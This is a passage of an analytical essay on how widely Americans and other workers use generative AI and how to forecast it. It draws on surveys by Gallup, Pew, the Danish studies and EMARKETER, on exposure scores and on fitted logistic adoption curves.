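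The polling company Gallup has the best record of how often Americans use AI at work. The August 2026 figures come from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Most of the earlier ones come from its quarterly articles by Kemp (2025, 2026), *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* and *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*.

| Survey | A few times a year or more | A few times a week or more | Daily | Daily users as a share of all users |
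|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% | 20% |
| August 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% | 22% |
| November 2025 | 46% | 26% | 12% | 26% |
| February 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% | 26% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52% | 30% | 15% | 29% |
| August 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% | 30% |

The share of American workers who use AI is half, a third or one in six, depending on how often someone must use it to be counted. Daily users are the smallest group and the fastest growing. In the year to August 2026, daily use rose by 0.54 in log-odds and occasional use by 0.32.

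Neither survey reports the current share of working hours assisted by generative AI. Bick and colleagues estimated it at 1% to 7% in late 2024. Since then, the number of users has grown by a factor of about 1.7 while the average user's weekly hours using generative AI at work have stayed flat, which puts the present share somewhere between 2% and 12%. The flat average seems at odds with the growing share of daily users in Gallup's data, but shorter sessions or an influx of new, light users could explain the difference.

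Gallup breaks its figures down by industry and rank rather than by occupation. In August 2026, 44% of employees in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services used AI daily. The share in the other seven industries was between 8% and 17%. According to *Employee-leader AI use gap persists* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), 69% of leaders, 55% of managers and 40% of other staff used AI at work in late 2025.

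### From exposure scores to a ceiling

Exposure is the extent to which AI could help with the tasks that make up a job. The best-known scores come from Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who used human raters and a language model to judge the tasks listed in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. A task counts as exposed if access to a language model could halve the time an average worker needs for it, with no loss of quality. An occupation's score is the share of its tasks that are exposed, and it has three versions. Alpha, the strictest, counts only tasks that a language model could speed up this much by itself. Zeta, the loosest, also counts tasks that would need extra software built around the model, and beta gives those additional tasks half weight.

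Felten and colleagues (2021) scored occupations by how much they depend on abilities that AI has already demonstrated, and Webb (2020) looked for overlap between job tasks and the text of patents.

The natural ceiling on adoption in an occupation is the share of its workers who do at least one exposed task, not the share of its tasks that are exposed. Adoption is measured as a share of people, and someone who uses a chatbot for one task out of five is a user.

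In an invented example, insurance claims clerks and construction equipment operators each have ten tasks in their occupation, and each worker does five of them. (In Bick and colleagues' survey, the average worker did 4.7 of the ten tasks listed.) AI can help with eight of the clerks' tasks and one of the operators', so their exposure scores are 80% and 10%. Every clerk does at least three exposed tasks, so the ceiling for clerks is 100%. If each operator does a random five of the ten tasks, half of operators do the exposed one, and their ceiling is 50%.

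In general, if m of the ten tasks are exposed, the ceiling is:

1 - C(10 - m, 5) / C(10, 5)

Here C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. One exposed task gives a ceiling of 50%, two give 78% and three give 92%. Even if most of a job's tasks are not exposed, the ceiling on the share of workers who ever use AI can be high, while the ceiling on hours stays low.

### How well exposure predicts use

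Real clerks and operators do the opposite of what the example suggests. Bick and colleagues fitted a straight line to the zeta scores and actual rates of use to predict each occupation's rate. The table shows some of the largest gaps between predicted and actual rates.

| Occupation | Predicted from exposure | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and information research scientists | 55% | 87% |
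| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |
| Construction equipment operators | 20% | 61% |
| Shuttle drivers and chauffeurs | 30% | 56% |
| Insurance claims and policy clerks | 61% | 34% |
| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |
| Bank tellers | 52% | 18% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |

Bick and colleagues suggest that clerical workers have less freedom to experiment and handle confidential data under strict rules, while executives and repairers decide for themselves how to work. That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly. Some of the individual figures are also imprecise, because the comparison includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents, for which the standard error would be about 11 points. The largest misses in any such list are partly due to chance. The clerical pattern is more convincing than the 61% for construction equipment operators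 because it recurs in half a dozen related jobs.

The Felten score explains 53% of the differences in use across all occupations, zeta 50% and beta 40%. Webb's patent score explains 23%, alpha under 5%, and a machine-learning score from 2018 less than 1%.

Exposure scores predict generative AI use less well for individuals than for occupations. A worker's exact occupation explains about 18% of the variation in who uses it, and the occupation's exposure score alone explains 8% or 9%. Most of the variation is between people with the same job title.

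Occupations rank the same way in Europe, but far fewer workers use generative AI. *From Exposure to Adoption* used face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 2024 and rated their occupations for exposure with a version of the Eloundou scheme. In the least exposed fifth of jobs, 1.5% of workers used generative AI, compared with nearly 25% in the most exposed fifth. Controlling for education, computer use, industry and workplace removed about half of the link between exposure and use.

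The European data also show that exposure scores are a poor guide to how many workers use AI. Each occupation has the same score in every country, yet the share of workers using AI ranged from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg. In Romania and Portugal, even people in highly exposed jobs rarely used it. Exposure made the most difference in countries where more people worked on computers and, among those countries, where more workers received training.

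In Korea, 51.8% of workers had used generative AI for their jobs by mid-2025. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* plotted use in each occupation against the Felten score of AI exposure and found systematically higher use in more exposed occupations. Professionals, managers and office staff used it most, and service, sales and manual workers used it least.

Forecasters can therefore use exposure scores to rank occupations reasonably well by adoption. They can't use the scores to estimate the final level of adoption, because many occupations are already far above the rate their scores predict and others are far below it.

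### Why better models move the ceiling

The scores in these comparisons describe what GPT-4, a model from 2023, could do. Yin and colleagues (2026), cited by Bick and colleagues, applied the Eloundou method with newer models and got notably different scores. Baily, Byrne and colleagues cite the same work in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, a review of AI's likely effect on the economy, to warn that exposure measures are highly sensitive to their assumptions.

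Part of the instability comes from the yes-or-no threshold. A task counts as exposed only if AI at least halves the time it takes, which means doubling productivity. A task on which AI raises productivity by 90% therefore counts as unexposed, and a modest improvement in the model can make many such tasks exposed at once. In the invented example, two newly exposed tasks would raise the operators' ceiling from 50% to 92%, while the clerks' ceiling could not move. Ceilings are least reliable for the manual and service jobs with the most non-users.

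Bick and colleagues describe the process without a threshold. A worker uses AI for a task if the gain in productivity, g, is larger than that worker's cost of adopting it. The cost includes learning, risk and the employer's rules. The share of workers who use AI for the task is then:

a = F(g)

F(g) is the share of workers whose cost is below g. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 100% of the task's output, 40% of workers use a tool that raises productivity by 40%, and 60% use a better model that raises it by 60%, even if the workers and the job stay the same.

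Generative AI can also become easier to use with experience. Among people who already used it at work, those who had been using it for six months used it for 0.4 more tasks than recent starters, or about 9% more. Enthusiasts may have started earlier, so Bick and colleagues used the adoption rates of other people who do the same tasks, which don't depend on a worker's own enthusiasm. Workers whose other tasks suited AI were more likely to use it for the task in question, and to use it at home. This fits the idea that people learn to use AI on an easy task and then apply it to others, although the method assumes that enthusiasts don't seek out AI-friendly duties within their broad occupation.

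### Danish workers and their employers

Employers can make generative AI easier or harder for workers to adopt. The best evidence on their role comes from Denmark, where the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to the technology, including accountants, journalists, office clerks, software developers and teachers. Statistics Denmark sent the invitations to people's official digital mailboxes and linked their answers to government records of their jobs, earnings and education.

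In *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) found that 41% of workers in the first survey had used ChatGPT for their jobs. The survey ran from November 2023 to January 2024 and drew about 18,000 complete responses. About 65% of marketing professionals had used ChatGPT for work, compared with fewer than 20% of financial advisors, even though all the surveyed occupations were chosen because AI could help with their work.

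Most workers already believed that ChatGPT was useful, and thought it could halve the time for about a third of their tasks. But only 23% of those who thought this about a particular task planned to use ChatGPT for it in the next two weeks. Humlum and Vestergaard told a random selection of workers about experts' estimates of the time savings, but this did not change their use of ChatGPT. The obstacles workers named most often were employer restrictions and a need for training.

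By the second survey, in late 2024, many employers had changed their policies on chatbots. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) reports that employers encouraged 43% of workers to use chatbots and banned only about 6% from using them. About 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces responded, enough to compare similar people in the same occupation under different policies.

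| | Employer does not encourage use | Employer encourages use |
|---|---|---|
| Has used a chatbot for work | 47% | 83% |
| Uses one daily for work | 8% | 21% |
| Gender gap in use, men minus women | 11.9 points | 5 points |

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), a later version of the study, breaks down chatbot use by employer policy in more detail. Where employers offered no encouragement, no chatbot of their own and no training, about 40% of workers had used a chatbot for work and 7% did so daily. Where employers offered all three, 93% had used one for work and 28% did so daily.

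Employers didn't assign these policies at random. A company might encourage AI because its staff already like it or would have adopted it anyway. Humlum and Vestergaard found that firms that encouraged use were a little younger, more productive and more often private, but these traits explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations. The results held after they controlled for the firm and each worker's mix of tasks. They also held when coworkers' reports of the policy replaced the worker's own, a useful check since a keen user may be more likely to notice encouragement. These checks can't rule out unrecorded differences in workplace culture. The true effect is probably smaller than 36 points, though hidden differences would have to be large to eliminate it.

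The gender gap narrowed partly because gaps in percentage points shrink as use approaches 100%. Assuming each group has equal numbers of men and women, the log-odds gap is 0.48 without encouragement and 0.36 with it. If the log-odds gap had stayed at 0.48 while use rose to 83%, the percentage-point gap would still have fallen to about 6.7 points. So roughly three-quarters of the narrowing comes from the higher level of use, and the rest suggests that encouragement helped women somewhat more than men.

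In the same figures, about 80% of women with encouraging employers used chatbots, compared with about 41% of women and 53% of men without them. A forecaster who saw only the less supportive workplaces might have concluded that use among women would level off at a lower rate than among men, even though women in the same occupations were already using chatbots at twice the rate where employers encouraged it. The gap reflected conditions at work far more than any limit on how many women would use the technology.

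If encouragement caused the whole difference, extending it to every workplace would have raised use in these 11 occupations from about 62% to 83%. That estimate is generous, and it applies to office work that suits chatbots. Encouragement would presumably raise use less in jobs such as animal caretaking.

Generative AI use can also spread among workers whose employers have not adopted it. Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026), in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, surveyed 3,362 public-sector workers in ten countries in March 2025. In the EU countries, 65% used generative AI, but only 19% said that their organisation had adopted AI. The British share using generative AI had risen from 22% in the team's 2023 survey to 55%. These levels are probably too high, because the team recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid survey takers, and did not weight the answers.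 Those limitations less easily explain the gap between workers' use and their organisations' adoption.

### Gender and age within the same occupation

Occupation accounted for most of women's lead in computer use in 1984 but accounts for little of men's lead in generative AI use. In the European study, the gender gap was 5.6 percentage points among people of similar age, education and seniority. Controlling for occupation, computer use and job content reduced it to 4.4 points, and adding industry, workplace size and employment status reduced it to 4.0.

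The gender gap in AI use was widest in the jobs where AI was most useful. In the most exposed fifth of European jobs, the share of men using AI was 7.5 percentage points higher than the share of women, while in the least exposed fifth there was no clear difference. Fewer than 2% of people in the least exposed jobs used AI, so a large gap was impossible there.

In Denmark in 2023, the gap in generative AI use between men and women in the same occupation was 16 percentage points. It was still 12 points when Humlum and Vestergaard compared coworkers at the same workplace with similar tasks, age, experience and earnings. In Korea, men led by 6.7 points after controlling for occupation, industry, education and income.

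Age gaps also remain among similar workers. Within the same occupation, each additional year of age lowered a Danish worker's chance of having used ChatGPT for work by 0.7 percentage points, or 21 points between a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old. The full set of controls reduced this gap to about 14 points. In Korea, use was 32 points higher among workers in their twenties than among similar workers in their fifties, and 14 points higher among those in their forties.

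In the public-sector survey, 77% of under-30s and 56% of over-60s used generative AI, a gap of 21 points. The gender gap was only three points. Some of the age gap reflects differences between countries, because half of the South African respondents were under 30 and South Africa had by far the highest use.

Comparing people in the same job shrinks these gaps by a fifth to a third in the studies that report results with and without this adjustment. Most of the gender gap is therefore between men and women in the same job, which makes it easier to close than the gap in computer use, because they don't have to change jobs first. The cause of the remaining gap is unclear. Two Danish coworkers with the same tasks and employer can still differ in confidence, training or worry about mistakes, and the surveys measure these only roughly.

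Differences between demographic groups explain little of the variation in who uses AI at work. In Bick and colleagues' data, the task alone explains 11.2% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it. Adding sex, age, race and education raises this to 12.7%, and adding a separate term for each individual raises it to 44%. Some people use AI for nearly everything they do, while others with the same job and background hardly use it.

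### Two surveys show growth and one a fall

Surveys of AI use at work no longer show the same trend. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) tracks three American series. In its November update, the series from Gallup and from Bick and colleagues show the share of workers using AI at work still rising towards half, while the series from Hartley and colleagues shows a decrease.

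Surveys report different levels of AI use because they ask different questions and cover different age groups. Gallup asks about AI of any kind, counts people who use it a few times a year, and includes workers over 64. Bick and colleagues ask only about generative AI and exclude workers over 64. Baily and colleagues point out that Pew found only 21% of workers using AI for at least some of their work in September 2025, when Gallup's figure was more than twice as high. Wording can also change the result within a single survey. In Korea, 51.8% had ever used generative AI for work, but only 37.4% had done so in the previous week.

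Disagreement over whether use is rising or falling is harder to dismiss, since each survey should at least be consistent with itself. Sampling error could explain a small difference. Bick and colleagues survey about 3,500 workers in each wave, so a change of two points between waves could be chance even with a perfectly random sample. Their respondents also choose to join an online panel, and a shift in who joins could change the result further. Gallup recruits its panel at random and surveys more than 20,000 employees each quarter, so it is the most reliable of the three for small changes. If the Hartley survey asks about current use, the fall it found may reflect people who stopped using generative AI. If it asks whether people have ever used generative AI at work, a real fall is nearly impossible unless users leave the workforce, and the sample is the more likely cause.

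Each result implies a different plateau. If the fall is real, work use may have peaked below half of all workers, and a standard growth curve, which can only rise, would be the wrong model. In Gallup's figures, growth in occasional use has slowed to one or two points a quarter, so occasional use could level off between 50% and 60%. Use several times a week is still below a third but has kept rising by two or three points a quarter, and it could keep growing for years after occasional use levels off. Bick and colleagues' results leave the most room for growth, because most occupations are below 50% and experience seems to lead people to use AI for more of their work.

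In Gallup's November 2025 survey, 49% of workers said they never used AI, and the share of total users had risen by only one point in a quarter. Gallup described that share as flat when it reported the results in January 2026, and a forecaster could have taken this for a plateau. By the February survey, the share had risen four points. Daily and weekly use kept growing throughout the pause.

Executives expect little further growth in the number of companies that use AI. The Stanford monitor also reports a survey of senior executives in seven countries, conducted between May and July 2026, in which firms in most countries expected to use generative AI less over the next three years. American, British and German firms expected the largest falls. On balance, only 4% of firms expected to go from using no AI to using some. But a company counts as a user whether one employee or every employee has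 a chatbot, so even an accurate forecast of this kind would be little help in predicting how many workers will use one.

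## Forecasts of how many people will use generative AI

Most published forecasts of generative AI use project a national total. Deloitte's prediction that women would catch up with men by the end of 2025 is unusual because it concerns a gap between groups. Forecasters also count different things, including monthly users, working hours assisted by AI and companies with a subscription, so most of their numbers need converting before they can be compared.

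### EMARKETER's successive editions

EMARKETER, a market research company, has revised its forecast of American users at least once a year since 2023, so its forecasts can be back-tested. It counts internet users of any age who enter a prompt into a system such as ChatGPT or Gemini at least once a month. It bases the forecast on other organisations' survey and web traffic data, historical trends, and demographic and economic factors, but gives no formula, so the forecast presumably relies partly on judgment.

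Some editions of EMARKETER's forecast give generative AI users as a share of internet users, and others give them as a share of the whole population. *Generative AI hits 100 million user milestone in US* (2024) puts that year's 100.1 million users at 32.6% of internet users, and *Generative AI's rapid growth moderates as users assess the technology's potential* (2024) puts them at 29.3% of the population. Internet users were therefore about 90% of the population in 2024, and this ratio converts one share to the other.

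| Edition | Users in 2026 | Last year given | Users in that year | Share of population | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | 2025 | about 116 million | 34.0% | about 135 million |
| 2024 | about 126 million | 2026 | about 126 million | about 37% | about 135 million |
| 2025 | about 133 million | 2029 | 163 million | 47.4% | about 207 million |
| Early 2026 | 152.9 million | 2030 | 189.3 million | about 54% | about 209 million |

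EMARKETER doesn't publish a ceiling, so the last column comes from fitting a logistic curve to each edition's figures. A different curve would give different numbers. The 2025 edition's figures come from Bourne (2025), who expected yearly growth to slow from 9.8% in 2026 to 5.8% in 2029 in *GenAI User Forecast 2025*. The 47.4% comes from MediaPost's *Stock Platform Predicts GAI Growth, Use*.

The implied ceiling rose from about 40% of the population in the 2024 edition to about 60% in the 2025 edition. The next revision, EMARKETER's *GenAI platform growth slows as search, shopping, and at-work uses dominate*, hardly changed it. That revision raised the forecast for 2026 by about 20 million users and kept later growth slow, so Americans would reach roughly the same ceiling sooner. On that curve, only about 20 million more people would start using generative AI after 2030.

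EMARKETER's 2023 edition, *The huge surge of new generative AI users will slow*, came close on total users. It forecast that 34.0% of the population would use generative AI in 2025, and the 2025 edition put the figure at about 35%. This is a lenient test because both numbers come from EMARKETER. The later editions were less accurate, even against EMARKETER's own count. For 2026, the 2024 edition was about 18% too low, and the 2025 edition, forecasting only a year ahead, was about 13% too low. EMARKETER now counts more users than the ceiling of 135 million that its 2024 figures implied.

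In the 2023 edition of EMARKETER's forecast, men outnumbered women among users by about two to one, a gap it expected to narrow "somewhat" by 2025. It expected usage to rise from about 35% to about 54% among both 18-to-24-year-olds and 25-to-34-year-olds. By February 2026, Pew Research Center found that 66% of under-30s used chatbots, and that men and women used them at almost the same rate. EMARKETER had underestimated how far the gender gap would close, but its forecast of total users was still about right.

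Independent surveys suggest that recent editions of EMARKETER's forecast are too low, though none uses the same definition. S&P Global (2025) found that 46% of online adults used at least one generative AI tool in 2025, above the 40.6% of internet users that EMARKETER had forecast for 2026. Pew's 49% of adults is about 132 million people, which would be consistent with EMARKETER's 152.9 million if around 20 million children and teenagers also used the tools every month.

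The highest figures come from the polling company SSRS. Its *Weekly AI Usage Up 36 Million Americans in Three Months* (2026) reports that weekly chatbot use rose from 52% of adults in February 2026 to 65%, or 175.5 million people, in May. That is more people than EMARKETER expects in 2027, even though SSRS counts only adults who use chatbots weekly. According to SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026), each wave covered about 1,000 adults, so chance alone is very unlikely to produce a 13-point jump. But SSRS's February figure for weekly use was higher than Pew's figure for any use that month, so they can't both be right. SSRS tracks each major chatbot separately, and naming the products may remind people of use they would otherwise forget. SSRS's figures are probably too high compared with Pew's, and another wave is needed to confirm the size of the jump.

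Worldwide forecasts are cruder. MediaPost also reports that Stocklytics, a stock-analysis platform, raised its forecast for 2030 by 220 million, to 952 million users. ChatGPT alone had reached about 10% of the world's adults, more than 500 million people, by July 2025, so the raised forecast already looks low.

### What the expert panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that answers questions about AI every month. Its 339 members include computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The panel's main adoption question is about intensity of use, namely what percentage of American working hours generative AI will assist, as measured by the survey that Bick and colleagues run or a similar one.

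The median expert expected AI to assist 18% of US work hours in 2030, and the median member of the public expected 10%. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a prediction market page that quotes the panel, also lists forecasts of 4% for 2025 and 8% for 2027.

The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which draws on data that Bick and colleagues collect, reports that the share of assisted hours rose from 4.1% in the third quarter of 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. If the rise was even, the share was about 5.5% in late 2025, so the panel's 2025 forecast of 4% was too low.

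The forecasts were too low mostly because they started from too low a baseline. Forecasters saw a figure of 2%, taken from an early version of the paper by Bick and colleagues. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and the panel's organisers now use the midpoint, 4.1%. The experts overestimated growth, because their forecasts implied that assisted hours would double in about a year, and the hours rose by about a third.

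| End of | Median expert | Straight line in percentage points | Straight line in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% | 9% |
| 2030 | 18% | 12% | 18% |

The two lines extend the measured rise from 2024 to 2026. The experts' forecast for 2030 requires growth of more than a quarter each year. If hours instead keep rising by the same number of points each year, they will end up closer to the public's answer than to the experts'. Both lines rest on two measurements, the first with a wide error range, so neither is a strong reason to reject the experts' forecast.

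The median expert gave a one-in-four chance that the 2030 share would be below 9%. Across all the panel's questions, about half of the variation in forecasts came from individual experts' uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. The prediction market's median is just above 20%, but the market has very little trading. The 18% forecast may also be out of date, since Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the panel raised its expectations of AI's impact between mid-2025 and spring 2026.

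The panel also forecast that 15% of adults would use AI daily for companionship, emotional support or something similar by 2030, up from 6%. That 6% looks high, because in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), only one adult in ten had ever used a chatbot for emotional support, and fewer had used one for companionship. If the starting figure is wrong, the forecast may miss for the same reason as the one for working hours.

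### Curves fitted to generative AI

Researchers have published few Bass or logistic fits for generative AI, despite how much has been written about it. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, note that only a few studies model the spread of AI quantitatively, and several of those deal with patents or companies rather than people.

Epoch AI fitted an S-curve to data from Ramp, a corporate card company, on which of its customers pay for AI products. The share was approaching 40% of American businesses in 2025, and the curve projected about 80% by 2028. Epoch AI called the fit naive. Ramp's customers lean towards technology and finance, though the researchers reweighted them by industry. Adoption was also around the curve's midpoint at best, which is too early to estimate the ceiling reliably.

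Epoch AI also extended the historical trend in how long American households took to adopt technologies such as electricity and the telephone. The trend implied 10% use about 8 years after ChatGPT's release and 70% after about 13 years, or late 2035. ChatGPT reached weekly use by 10% of Americans in just under two years, and by 30% about six months later. Epoch AI acknowledged that the historical sample included only technologies that eventually reached 70% of households. The method can therefore estimate when a technology will reach 70%, but not whether it will.

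*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) models the spread of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and compares its assumed growth rate, k, with rates fitted to other data. Nine yearly surveys of companies by the consultancy McKinsey gave a k of 0.25. The share of American job adverts that mention AI gave 0.13, with a poor fit. The paper assumes 0.85 for its fastest group. A logistic curve takes about 4.4/k years to rise from a tenth of its ceiling to nine-tenths, so these rates imply roughly 18, 34 and 5 years. The rates differ partly because they measure different things, but a forecaster looking for a published growth rate for AI could use any of them, and the choice would greatly change the forecast.

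### One projection with and without age groups

Pew's figures can be used to test how much demographic detail changes a forecast. Chatbot use among American adults rose from 33% in August 2024 to 49% in February 2026. The test projects this share to February 2030 in two ways, from the overall figures alone and from separate curves for four age groups, and repeats each projection under two assumed ceilings on adoption.

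The first ceiling is 95%, close to where the internet and smartphones have ended up. The second is 70%, a little above the 66% that under-30s have already reached. For each ceiling L, the calculation converts a share p to:

z = ln(p / (L - p))

If adoption follows a logistic curve, z rises by the same amount every year. With a ceiling of 95%, z for the total rose by 0.69 in eighteen months, from -0.63 to 0.06. Four more years at that pace would add 1.85, bringing z to 1.91 and the share to 82.8%. The age-based forecast repeats this calculation for each age group and weights the results by the population shares assumed earlier (20%, 33%, 24% and 23%, from youngest to oldest).

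| Adults using chatbots in February 2030 | Ceiling 70% | Ceiling 95% |
|---|---|---|
| From the total alone | 67.8% | 82.8% |
| From four age groups | 66.4% | 82.4% |
| From men and women separately | 67.0% | 80.7% |

Changing the ceiling on adoption moves the forecast by about 15 percentage points, while including age groups moves it by less than 1.5 points, even though the gap between the youngest and oldest adults is 43 points. The national total already reflects slow adoption among older people, so forecasting the groups separately and then combining them changes little. Several S-curves a few years apart also add up to a curve that closely resembles a single S-curve.

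The forecasts for each age group are less believable than the combined forecast. With a ceiling of 95%, the method puts use in 2030 at 90% among people aged 30 to 49 but 85% among under-30s, because use rose less among under-30s between the two surveys. Splitting by sex gives a similar result, with women ten points ahead of men by 2030. Much of this probably comes from survey error and Pew's change of wording, which the method treats as a trend.

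Survey error also matters more than age does. If the true totals were 34% and 48%, each one point away from Pew's figures, the forecast with a 95% ceiling would fall to about 80%. If they were 32% and 50%, it would rise to about 85%. The change in the question's wording could have a similar effect. If the new wording would have produced 30% in 2024 instead of 33%, growth was faster than it looks, and the forecast would be 86%.

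Age affects the forecast if age groups have different ceilings on adoption. Capping adoption at 50% for over-65s and 95% for everyone else lowers the 2030 forecast from 82% to 77%. But the 50% is an assumption, and the size of the age gap gives no reason to choose it over 70% or 90%.

Pew's next surveys should help to choose between the two ceilings for the whole population. The curves reach 57% and 60% in February 2027, which would be hard to tell apart with a single survey, and 63% and 69% a year later. EMARKETER's forecast looks cautious even beside the curve with the lower ceiling. That curve implies about 183 million adult chatbot users in 2030, even with no population growth, while EMARKETER expects 189.3 million users of all ages.

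### AI inside search and office software

All of these figures depend on who counts as a user. In Pew's 2026 survey, 49% of adults said they use chatbots, and 60% said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Counting both activities as use gives a figure of at least 60%, which is at least 11 points higher than counting chatbots alone. Closing the gender gap in chatbot use would add about 1.5 points.

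The wider definition also narrows the age gap. Among under-30s, 72% read the summaries, compared with 38% of over-65s. The difference is 34 points, or 1.4 in log-odds, versus 43 points, or 1.9, for chatbots. Older people already search the web, so they come across generative AI without deciding to try it. The share who weren't sure whether they read the summaries was 10% among all adults and 14% among over-65s. Use will be harder to measure in surveys as AI becomes less visible.

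EMARKETER counts people who enter prompts into Grammarly, a writing assistant, but not people who only read summaries such as Google's AI Overviews. It noted in 2024 that including generative AI in Google Search would make the share of people counted as users much higher. Leaving out summaries has since become harder to defend. Elliott and Liu (2026), in *US GenAI Consumer Adoption Forecast H1 2026*, expect most new growth to come from Google's tools. They also expect more people to use Google's Gemini chatbot or AI Mode, a conversational form of search, than ChatGPT in 2027. Someone who reads a summary can become a user seconds later by typing a follow-up question in AI Mode.

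Office software raises the same difficulty. Pew found that 17% of adults use Microsoft's Copilot and 24% use Google's Gemini, but both names cover a chatbot and features in email and document programs. Someone who clicks a button to shorten an email may not think of it as using a chatbot. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* reports that 57% of Americans use AI for personal purposes and about one in five use it for work, while Pew found that 38% of employed adults use chatbots for tasks at work, so the two work figures can't describe the same kind of use.

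*Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) describes three stages of adoption, in which people first try a chatbot for the novelty, then get help inside the tools they already use, and finally hand tasks to an agent that plans and acts. Most surveys were designed for the first stage. Because the later stages might draw people away from chatbots, a forecast of chatbot users could turn out too high even as generative AI spreads faster than expected.

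### Prices, new capabilities and organisations

The forecasts also assume, usually implicitly, that basic use stays free. According to Epoch AI, about 20 million of ChatGPT's 500 million users had paid subscriptions in April 2025, a smaller share than in January 2024, when 6 million of 110 million did. If AI companies restricted the free versions to save computing power, occasional users would probably leave first, and monthly totals such as EMARKETER's would fall more than the number of assisted working hours. Adoption gaps measured while the product was free would not have predicted this drop.

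Better models have the opposite effect and raise the ceiling. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) calls a single logistic curve's failure to allow for this "low ceiling bias." It instead uses three overlapping curves, for older machine learning, for generative AI and agents, and for autonomous systems, each of which adds to the limit. Roman and Bertolotti let the ceiling in their model rise continuously as related technologies develop. Both approaches are reasonable and fit the history of EMARKETER's forecasts, whose implied ceiling rose by half in one year. But they make forecasting harder. A curve with three ceilings, three growth rates and three starting dates can match almost any early data, and there is no data yet for the later waves.

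In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI will keep improving quickly and call it transformative. But they argue that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects on society more than the speed of technical progress will. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They think institutions can remove such bottlenecks, so their argument is about the pace of AI's effects rather than a fixed limit on them.

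The argument applies better to the share of working hours in which people use generative AI than to the number of people who have ever used it. Anyone with a phone can try a chatbot, and many workers use one before their employer has adopted AI, so organisations do little to limit that number. By the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of American workers had used generative AI for work in the past week, according to the FRED Blog, but it assisted only 6.3% of working hours and saved an estimated 2.2%. Raising the share of hours much further probably requires changing how teams divide work and who checks the results.

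If organisations change at a steady rate, the straight-line forecast of 12% of working hours in 2030 is the better guide. The experts' forecast of 18% requires either faster reorganisation or tools good enough for workers to hand over whole tasks without reorganisation. The age, sex and occupation of today's users don't help to choose between the two forecasts.
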